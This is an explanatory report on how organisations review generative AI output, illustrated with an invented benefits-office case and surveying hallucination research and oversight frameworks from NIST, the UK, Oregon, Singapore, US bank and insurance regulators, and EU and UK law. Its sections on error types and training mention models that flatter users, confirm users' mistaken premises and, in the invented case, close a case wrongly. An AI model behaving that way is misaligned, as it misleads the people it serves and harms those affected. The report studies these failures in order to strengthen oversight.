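# Human review of generative AI in business and public services: what risk frameworks require and where review fails

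## What human review of generative AI is, and what it is meant to prevent

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, code or actions in response to a request. Most of it runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text fitted to a very large body of writing. Businesses and public bodies use it to draft letters, summarise files, answer customers and write software. Some of the output is wrong, so they usually promise human review, meaning that a person will check it.

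Human review can mean quite different arrangements. With a human-in-the-loop, a person must check or approve an output before it takes effect. Under supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Some organisations only check a sample afterwards, or review outputs only after a complaint. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts oversight as meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the decisions.

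An invented case illustrates the differences. A woman writes to her town's benefits office to ask whether she keeps her housing allowance now that her adult son has moved back in with her. A language model drafts the reply from her letter and her file.

### How fluent text comes to be false

A language model writes text one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next piece is, given the text so far, then picks one and adds it. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model until its predictions fit a very large collection of writing. This procedure does not look up facts. Many products add a search step that supplies the model with documents, but the model still writes in the same way. If the rule allows 28 days, the sentence "You must report this change within 14 days" is wrong but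 just as fluent as the correct one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). All three gave wrong answers (a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme), and none declined to answer. In an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

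Their explanation is statistical. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them well. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that appears too rarely in that text. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because these appear often. The researchersVtreat the model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and false, and test it on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. A pretrained model's error rate is then at least roughly twice the classifier's, provided that false candidates far outnumber valid ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. In a simplified setting, they also show that if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

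All this holds even if the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain them, and Duke University Libraries' *It's 2026. Why Are LLMs Still Hallucinating?* (2026) explains that a model may state a false claim with full confidence if the claim appears often enough in that text. For the benefits office, the model will probably explain correctly what a housing allowance is, but it is more likely to get the local income limit wrong, which changed in April.

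Later stages of training reduce these errors, but the usual tests undermine that work by rewarding guesses. Most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues point to a set of short factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the company's GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Choosing between them by accuracy alone would favour o4-mini, even though it leaves reviewers more errors to catch.

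Training also makes models more likely to agree with users. People rate responses during training, and they prefer responses that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). This matters in an office whose correspondents often have the rules wrong. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) discusses people who use chatbots in place of a lawyer. It says that probably the most likely outcome, and the most worrying, is that the model accepts the user's mistaken legal premise and builds its answer on it. If the woman writes that she knows she loses the allowance once another adult moves in, the draft may simply confirm it.

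Researchers disagree about whether better models will end hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because abstaining can reduce right answers as well as wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues found this when they had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. An office that wants a draft for every letter can't let the model abstain, so it should expect some drafts to contain false statements.

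### The errors a reviewer faces

| Error | What goes wrong | In the reply about the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication (often called hallucination) | The output states something false or non-existent as fact | It cites a section of the allowance rules that does not exist |
| Omission | The output leaves out something the reader needs | It does not mention that she must report her son's income |
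| Misreading of a source | The source is real but does not support the statement | It cites the right rule and gives the income limit for couples |
| Biased judgement | The output treats people differently on irrelevant grounds | It asks for extra proof of residence because her surname is foreign |
| Wrong action | An AI agent, a system that carries out steps itself, takes a step it should not | It closes her case instead of updating her household |

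*HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models in small artificial worlds where the truth is fully known, argues against calling every such failure hallucination, because misreading a fact and trusting misinformation need different remedies. Reviewers also need to handle them differently.

Fabrication is the easiest to check, since the cited item either exists or does not, and in some settings it has become rare. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, says Stanford researchers took the original prompts for fifty known weaknesses of language models and repeated them on twenty newer models. According to the report, the newest hardly ever invented references, though the tendency to flatter the user had grown. Fabrication persists in other settings. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models on writing code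 and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named did not exist; the best of the five was about level with the best model of 2024. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes invented material in court filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026.

Misreading of sources has proved harder to reduce than invention of them. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and coding, each followed by further questions, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge then fetched the sources and checked whether each one existed and whether it supported the claim. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still failed about 30% of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, on the research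 questions, web search cut that model's failures on the existence of the source from 38.6% to 7%, but its failures on support only from 83.9% to 29.5%.

The 30% figure is not a forecast for routine letters, because the questions were deliberately obscure and newer models have come out since. The gap between the two kinds of failure is more useful, because it shows that a reviewer who only confirms that a linked page exists has checked the part that search had already mostly fixed. Checking whether the source supports a claim is slow. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to extract and verify some 120 claims from ten responses, and they disagreed about whether the source supported the claim in about one case in thirteen. Assistants also did poorly on news questions, which are more ordinary. SUCCESS's *How to Fact-Check Chatbot Answers Without Slowing Down Work* reports an October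 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in which 45% of assistants' answers about the news had at least one major problem.

This kind of measurement does not count omissions. Fan and colleagues divide the number of unsupported claims by the number of claims they could check, so a missing sentence is not included in either number. Reviewers have a similar difficulty, because they can only notice an omission if they already know what a complete letter contains.

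Bias is hard to spot for a different reason. A request for proof of residence looks reasonable in one letter, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares many. Bias also does not necessarily fade with newer models. In the Stanford study that Губайловский describes, a stereotyped portrayal of Black women as "resilient" persisted for more than three years.

The main problem with wrong actions is timing. Someone can read a false draft before it is used, but an AI agent that closes a person's case changes that person's situation before anyone has reviewed the decision.

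### Where a person can stand

In the most familiar position, a person approves each output. A caseworker opens the draft beside the woman's letter and file, corrects it and sends it. Only this position guarantees that a person sees every draft before it reaches a citizen. Its weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even against other evidence. Time pressure, the rarity of errors and trust in the machine can all contribute to it. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Its example is a risk-scoring tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017. Officers made the final decisions about suspects but frequently followed the score. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of bias by itself, because the scores may often have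 been right. Cases in which officers agreed with a wrong score would be stronger evidence.

An office can save time by requiring approval only for risky steps. The system answers questions about opening hours on its own, but a caseworker first approves anything that states or changes an entitlement, such as the reply about the allowance. Dinstein and Kim, two corporate privacy and technology executives writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly argue that a chatbot that tells customers where to find a form needs only periodic oversight, while one that approves reimbursements may need a person in the loop.

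Review then depends on choosing the right cases to send to a person. The EDPS would like a welfare system to alert an operator when, for example, income records conflict with what the applicant declared, but warns against assuming that it will. A system can register high uncertainty and continue anyway if nobody has built in a way to hand the case over. The wrong birthdays came with no warning, which is a reason to sort letters by a fixed rule based on their subject and treat the model's own confidence as an extra signal.

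Under supervision, the system sends replies automatically while an officer watches on a screen and can stop a reply or switch the system off. This can work if the officer has enough time to react and an interface that supports it. When a letter goes out within seconds, the officer has little time and little support from the interface. The officer is more likely to notice several letters with the same wrong income limit than the one letter to this woman.

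Checking a sample of letters after they are sent does not prevent individual errors. At the end of the month, a senior caseworker picks fifty sent letters at random and compares them with the files. The woman's letter is probably not among them, and if it is, the office has to write to her again. The check does let the office estimate its escaped errors, which are wrong outputs that passed review and took effect. A large enough sample can also reveal unequal treatment that can't be seen in any single letter.

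The last stage of review is the appeal. The woman objects to a refusal, and a caseworker with the power to change the decision reads the case afresh. An appeal catches only errors that she notices and has a reason to contest. If a letter wrongly tells her she need do nothing, she will not object until the office asks for its money back.

### Review as one control among several

Organisations manage risk by identifying what could go wrong, assessing how likely and how harmful it is, treating the risks that are too large to accept, and monitoring whether the treatment works. They then repeat the process. Most of this work falls to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, because the provider that built it does not know how an error would affect the people the deployer serves, such as a tenant who is sent an incorrect letter.

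Human review belongs mainly under treatment, where it is one option among several. The benefits office could choose not to use the model for refusals. It could also supply the current rules with every request, insert fixed paragraphs on deadlines and appeal rights so that no draft can omit them, or deny the agent permission to close a case. Software can do some of the checking too. The automatic judge that Fan and colleagues built matched the human consensus on whether the source existed for 97% of claims, and on whether the source supported the claim for 88%. It would be sensible for software to check that a cited section exists and for the caseworker to check what it says. Sampling and appeals also belong under monitoring, since they show whether the other controls work, but only if somebody passes the results to the people who can change the system.

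More review is not always better. IAPP's contributors think that continuous human intervention in a tool that corrects colour and noise in photographs would probably add errors. In its checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) wants oversight in proportion to the risk, with heavier and more formal procedures where the threat to people's rights is high, and training and technical safeguards to support the reviewer. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) urge policymakers to regulate the whole human-in-the-loop system, because carelessly adding a person achieves little.

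### What the check is for

Crootof and colleagues list a range of roles that a person in the loop may have, including correcting errors, protecting dignity and carrying accountability. Organisations tend not to distinguish between these three, although a reviewer can fulfil one while failing the others.

To catch errors, a reviewer must know the subject, have the sources at hand and have enough time. Catching errors is also the only purpose of review that an office can test by counting errors, and if software did it better, the office would lose nothing by using software for it.

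The right to be heard is different, because it can matter even when the draft is correct. The woman may want to explain that her son is ill and pays nothing towards the rent. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, cites the American case *Morgan v. United States* for the principle that whoever hears a case must also decide it. A caseworker who approved the draft before she could explain this has not heard her, however carefully he read it. EU law reflects both concerns. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the AI Act makes human oversight a central requirement for high-risk systems, and that data protection law has long treated human intervention as a safeguard for the individual. The data protection rules apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on those rules, takes this to mean decisions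 made without meaningful human intervention.

The remaining purpose is to establish who is responsible. With a signature on the letter, the woman knows whom to hold to account and the office knows whom to ask, but the letter is no more accurate. If the caseworker had a minute for each draft and no access to the file, the signature mostly moves the blame onto someone who had little chance of finding the error. The EDPS warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, because contracts and existing liability rules distance the organisations that create AI products from the harm they cause.

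The purpose of a review also determines who should do it. IAPP contributors recommend a subject-matter expert to check accuracy and someone versed in the rules to check legal compliance. Reviewers with the right expertise may still lack authority. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

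## What voluntary frameworks and supervisory guidance ask for

Organisations setting up human review can draw on many published frameworks, most of them voluntary. In a voluntary framework, a public agency or standards body sets out what it considers good practice, and there is no fine for ignoring it. Supervisory guidance, in which a regulator tells banks or insurers what it regards as sound management, often has no legal force of its own either. Most of these documents ask for some form of human oversight, but they differ in how precisely they describe the reviewer's work, and few ask an organisation to check whether its reviewers catch errors.

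### NIST's framework and its profile for generative AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, published its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in 2023 for organisations of any size in any sector. The framework divides managing AI risk into four functions. An organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibility ("govern"), works out what the system is for and whom it could affect ("map"), then tests the system ("measure") and acts on the results ("manage").

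In July 2024, NIST published a companion document for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), which lists twelve risks. Five concern harmful uses or content: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, abusive imagery, and violent or hateful material. Another four are data privacy, intellectual property, environmental cost, and components from inadequately vetted suppliers. A reviewer in the benefits office would meet the remaining three most often: confabulation, harmful bias and "human-AI configuration".

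NIST uses "confabulation" to mean fabricated output, as well as output that departs from the request or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. It warns that a model can also confabulate the reasoning or citations that seem to justify its answer, which makes people trust the answer more. A caseworker therefore can't treat a plausible explanation as evidence that a draft is correct, and has to read the rule itself.

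Human-AI configuration is the risk that people and an AI system work badly together. Experts may distrust a system without good reason and lose its benefits, or they may rely on it too much as it grows more complex and reliable. NIST notes that this over-reliance, called automation bias, can make confabulation and harmful bias worse, so on its account the reviewer is a source of risk as well as a control.

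The obvious place to deal with that risk is a heading numbered GOVERN 3.2, on roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations and oversight. NIST suggests five actions there:

- Strengthen oversight with independent evaluations, in proportion to the risk.
- Consider adjusting roles across the life of a large or complex system, for example in testing, content moderation and incident response.
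- Define acceptable uses, including the kinds of query the system should refuse.
- Give users a way to send feedback, with thorough instructions and any means of recourse.
- Work out in advance what threats the system could pose.

Some of these actions would help the benefits office. The third, for instance, is a reason to bar the model from drafting refusals. But none of the five involves checking an output before it takes effect.

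Other parts of the profile come closer. NIST suggests verifying the sources and citations in outputs, both before deployment and during monitoring. It suggests human moderation "where appropriate" and in settings where models demonstrably perform poorly. It also suggests that organisations track the outcomes of their human-AI arrangements and record errors and near-misses. One action concerns overrides, in which a person changes or rejects the system's decision, but its stated purpose is only to learn whether they relate to content provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from. An office that did only this would record that a caseworker had corrected an income limit, then ask where the text came from.

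The profile has this emphasis because the public working group that informed it concentrated on four topics other than human review: governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. The effect is clearest in MAP 2.2. It recommends that organisations document how people will use and oversee the output, but the two suggested actions under it are about data sources and connections to outside networks. In an appendix, NIST says generative AI may warrant additional human review, but leaves each organisation to decide when.

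NIST is revising the main framework, its *AI Risk Management Framework*. In June 2026 the framework's web page carried a notice of the revision and still offered the July 2024 text of the generative AI profile. In August NIST described the new version as in progress and noted that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, had told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Human oversight is not on that list, so there is no sign yet of how the revision will treat it.

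NIST is also planning guidance on AI incidents. According to a trade press report, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency intends to update its core guidance on responding to computer security incidents and may add a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A wrong letter from a secure system could then count as an incident. Participants in the workshop behind the plan warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond. An officer watching automatic replies go out has the same difficulty.

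Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, but not against NIST's framework. The reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* calls the standard the "certifiable complement" to NIST's work. A certificate tells customers something about how an organisation manages AI, but not how many wrong drafts its reviewers let through.

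### Instructions for public servants

The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) sets out ten principles for departments and other public sector organisations. The fourth calls for meaningful human control at the right stages, and people must validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. Nobody can review a chatbot's replies in real time, so the department should test the product fully before launch, check the live tool regularly, and let users report a problem and prompt a human review.

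Under this principle, a chatbot on the benefits office's website could answer the woman's question without prior review, while a person would probably have to validate a decision to stop her allowance. The letter falls somewhere between the two. It makes no formal decision, but if it wrongly tells her that she has nothing to report, she may run up a debt. The ten principles do not define a high-risk decision or explain what validating one involves, so the office has to decide both itself.

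Several other principles affect review indirectly. Public bodies should label automated replies as such, and central departments must publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decisions. Teams need documented processes for review and escalation, and a board that oversees their AI work. They should also involve commercial colleagues early, because a contract can oblige the supplier to disclose how its system works.

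The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more specific about the qualities a reviewer needs. In *Human review*, a page for technical and compliance staff, the ICO asks for reviewers with appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence. The advisory group in the 2020 exam grades affair would not have met the requirement for authority.

Outsiders can judge the use of AI against a voluntary document even if no court enforces it. *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), published by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, assesses two AI tools against several of the Playbook's principles, including the one on human control. It argues that the safeguards against inaccurate information entering asylum decisions are inadequate, and that nobody has properly assessed how the tools affect the quality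 of those decisions. The opinion is a legal argument, not a ruling, but it shows that a department may have to answer for a voluntary promise of human control.

#### Oregon's two pages

The State of Oregon's short *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), issued in June under the state's policy on responsible AI use, is unusually concrete about what a reviewer should do with a particular output. Review is complete when a responsible individual confirms that the output is factually correct, appropriate for its use and something they will stand behind. The reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that," before the output is released.

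For each use of AI, the agency documents what needs review, who may review it and who gives final approval. It keeps and audits a log of reviews only if the use calls for it. An existing step, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket, is often enough.

The state works through one low-risk example, an internal use that affects nobody's rights. The reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong: names, dates, amounts, thresholds, references to policies, and any conclusions or recommendations. The AI system should make this easier by giving clear citations and traceable sources. For repetitive work, such as turning scanned pages into text, checking a sample may be enough. Uses that the state flags as higher-risk need a more detailed account of the risks and the review, with concrete safeguards, but the guidance does not specify those safeguards.

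The list of facts is useful because it would help the caseworker quickly find what to check in the housing allowance letter: the reporting deadline, the income limit and the section cited. It would be less useful for catching omissions, since every item on the list may be correct even if the letter never mentions the son's income. It also would not reveal that the office more often asks people with foreign surnames for extra proof.

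Oregon mentions sampling for low-risk uses, where it makes sense. Scanning payslips for a benefits claim is just as repetitive, but one misread digit could deprive someone of an allowance, and a sample would probably miss the error. The consequences of a single error matter more than repetitiveness in deciding whether to sample.

The sentence about responsibility only tests whether reviewers are willing to answer for the output. A caseworker with a minute for each draft can say it sincerely and still be wrong. It may make people more careful, though Oregon offers no evidence that it does. With existing approvals, sending the letter may count as the record of review, and that record looks the same whether the caseworker read the draft closely or not at all. The optional log might not help, since it names the reviewer and the content but need not show what the reviewer found.

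### Approval points for AI agents

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and a person who had to approve each step would save little time. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. The current version, dated May 2026, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

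IMDA therefore begins with what the agent can do. The risk depends on the range of its actions, whether anyone can reverse them and how freely it chooses its own steps. An organisation can reduce the risk before it assigns any reviewers, for instance by limiting the agent's tools. If the benefits office's agent can read case records but not change them, it can't close the woman's case by mistake, so no one needs to watch for that error.

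For the actions that remain, IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only after failures or at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it works without approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards. Closing a case would need approval at the second level because it changes a record, but at the third level only if the office had classified it as critical.

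Approval points still depend on the person who approves. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the launch statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), links automation bias to a system's past reliability. People may therefore check a more reliable agent less carefully. IMDA tells organisations to reserve approval for significant actions, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones, and to regularly audit whether oversight still works. It recommends training employees to oversee agents while maintaining their own basic skills. The May version also advises monitoring how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond.

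These two figures are easy to collect, and a three-second approval of a two-page letter is a clear warning. The override rate is harder to interpret. Suppose two caseworkers review the same 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain an error. The first changes 100 drafts, but only ten of her changes fix an error, and the other 90 improve the style of drafts that were already correct. Her override rate is 10%, and her detection rate, the share of wrong drafts she corrects, is 20%. The second changes only the 50 wrong drafts, for an override rate of 5% and a detection rate of 100%. A manager who looked only at override rates would wrongly conclude that the first caseworker was the better reviewer. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the system may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped reading.

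### Banks and insurers

Banks have long checked mathematical models, such as those that produce credit scores. In April 2026 the three main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The Federal Reserve's letter introducing the new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), asks banks to adapt their practices to the size of the risk and to their own size and complexity.

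The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving," according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The definition of a model also supports this exclusion, since it describes a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which would include a credit score but not a letter explaining the score to a customer. For the models it does cover, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

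Other laws still apply to banks, but the exclusion leaves them without model risk guidance written for generated text. The agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance at the same time. They planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, and any new guidance would come after that.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net, cites executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. They consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. In their view, financial institutions should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have done before generative AI.

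In the benefits office, for example, the model might keep using last year's income limit. A careful caseworker would correct it in every draft, but the error would return in the next one. Staff would make the same correction hundreds of times, and sooner or later a tired colleague would miss the error. Someone responsible for the whole process would have the new limit put into the system. That person would also notice if the number of drafts per caseworker had doubled since the office last reviewed its procedures.

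Checking individual outputs is still useful when someone is responsible for the whole process. A process owner who looks at totals and samples will not see that this woman's son is ill and pays nothing towards the rent. Some errors are also hard to undo, which is why IMDA wants approval before irreversible actions. The process owner also needs information about errors, and much of it comes from people who read single outputs. The regulators' objection applies most strongly to an organisation that relies only on individual checks, and less to one that uses them for consequential outputs and passes what reviewers find to someone who can change the system.

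The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together American state insurance regulators, has drafted optional questions that examiners can put to insurers about their use of AI, including how people review its decisions. The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the latest draft, which the NAIC working group planned to present for adoption in November 2026. Regulators using it would consider whether reviewers can really overturn, change or escalate a decision, and whether the insurer has records of cases in which they did. They would also consider whether the reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate the tool, how the review is designed, and whether the insurer can use measures such as override and escalation rates to show that the review works.

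Examiners would request documents as well as ask questions, so they would not have to rely on an insurer's own description of its controls. This goes further than Oregon's guidance, which relies largely on the reviewer's honesty. The measures have the same flaw as Singapore's, because an insurer could report a reasonable number of overrides and escalations without knowing how many wrong decisions its reviewers approved.

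### The documents compared

The table compares four of the documents. It covers only the ten principles of the UK Playbook and only the executive summary and introduction of Singapore's framework, though both documents have longer chapters on human oversight. A dash means the element does not appear in the part compared.

| Element | NIST, generative AI profile | UK Government, ten principles | IMDA, summary and introduction | State of Oregon |
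|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List AI systems and oversight roles | Publish records of algorithmic tools (central departments and some other bodies) | — | — |
| Risk tiers | Define tiers by possible harm and reliability | Single out high-risk decisions | Assess range of actions, reversibility and autonomy | Separate low-risk from higher-risk uses |
| Testing before use | Set minimum thresholds for approval | Test the product fully | Test accuracy, obedience to policy and use of tools | — |
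| Named reviewer | Define roles | — | Allocate responsibilities | State who reviews and who approves |
| Reviewer training | Develop certification in managing AI risks | Build skills, partly through free courses | Train employees in oversight | — |
| Time for review | — | — | Monitor response times | — |
| Measured detection rate | No, but document overrides | — | No, but monitor override rates and audit oversight | No, but audit the review log if necessary |
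| Monitoring | Monitor the system and human-AI outcomes | Check the live tool regularly | Monitor continuously | Refer to the national framework |
| Incident reporting | Record errors and near-misses, report incidents | Let users report issues | — | — |
| Supplier duties | Put quality and incident terms in contracts | Seek transparency through contracts | Define vendors' responsibilities | — |
| Appeal | Provide for appeal and override | Let users prompt a human review | — | Refer to the national framework |

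Risk tiers and monitoring appear in all four columns. Only Oregon asks an organisation to state who may review an output and who gives final approval. None of the four asks an organisation to measure a detection rate or to set aside enough time for review, although these two elements bear most directly on whether a check can work.

Reviewers need enough time to check what they approve. The two students who checked claims in the HalluHard study needed about five minutes for each claim. At that pace, a letter with six claims would take half an hour. Caseworkers should be faster with routine letters because they know the rules and have the file open, but an office that expects them to approve twenty letters an hour allows three minutes for each.

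## What binding rules require

Like the voluntary documents, the main binding rules set no minimum time for review. They attach consequences to whether a person really took part in a decision, and some list what that person must know, see and be free to do. The EU's AI Act regulates the system and the people who oversee it. Data protection law starts from the individual, and the central question is whether a human made the decision about her.

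### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's human oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is usually classed as high-risk because of its purpose, and an annex to the Act lists the qualifying purposes. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives employment screening, credit scoring and education as examples. The annex also covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits.

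Most everyday generative uses, such as summarising a meeting, translating a leaflet, writing code or drafting a press release, are not on the Act's high-risk list. Nor is a chatbot that gives out opening hours, though its provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Even for a listed purpose, the Act exempts a system that poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or prepares for a human assessment. The exemption does not cover a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their circumstances or behaviour.

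In the benefits office, the same model could be exempt or high-risk, depending on its task. If a caseworker has decided that the woman keeps her allowance and the model only drafts the letter, the exemption probably applies. If the model reads her file and proposes whether she keeps the allowance, the system is probably high-risk. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on the classification. These matter to any office that uses a general-purpose chatbot to propose such decisions, because the office may then legally become the system's provider and take on the provider's duties as well.

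Article 14 is addressed to providers. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
- Remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.
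- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or stop it.

The second item only requires the provider to enable awareness, which a notice above each draft ("AI can make mistakes, please check") would arguably do. Nobody has to check whether reviewers catch more errors after reading the notice. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

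Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The support requirement is the closest the article comes to a rule on workload. A manager who expects a hundred approvals an hour has arguably failed to provide that support, but the Act sets no numerical limit, so a court or regulator would have to decide.

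The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include the benefits office's, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. FEDIL explains that the delay is meant to allow time to put technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place.

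Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine generated it. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The Omnibus postponed a related duty, which requires providers to mark synthetic content, until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that this postponement does not extend to the other transparency duties.

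A notice on the town's website about new allowance rules would therefore need a label, unless someone had reviewed it and the town took editorial responsibility. The letter to the woman doesn't need one, because the office doesn't publish it. Article 50(4) doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. If an official skims the notice and misses a wrong income limit, readers get the error without the label that might have made them cautious. The Commission's draft guidelines on Article 50 are the natural place to define what counts as review.

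### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has dealt with automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

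The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might hope to escape it by placing an employee at the end of the process. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain the score.

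The judgment concerned a probability that one company sends to another, so it does not settle the status of a draft refusal written and approved in the same office, but its reasoning seems to apply when a caseworker follows such drafts in nearly every case. How strongly someone must rely on the output is still a question of fact for national courts.

While the EU regulation still applied in Britain, the ICO took the view that a reviewer's routine agreement with a system should not be enough on its own to make a decision solely automated. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) recounts that the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and also could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. Those reviewers' decisions might count as solely automated.

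#### The UK's new articles

The UK has since loosened its rules. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a more permissive framework that is built around safeguards and does not apply retroactively. An organisation may now generally make significant decisions by automated means alone if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

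Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive information such as health data. The woman's file mentions her son's illness. If the office relied on that in a solely automated decision, it would need either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

Article 22A also puts the test of human involvement into the statute: a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The ICO published draft guidance on these words on 31 March 2026. Refusing housing support is one of its examples of a decision with legal effect, so the benefits office is clearly within scope. In the chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects the person involved to:

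- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

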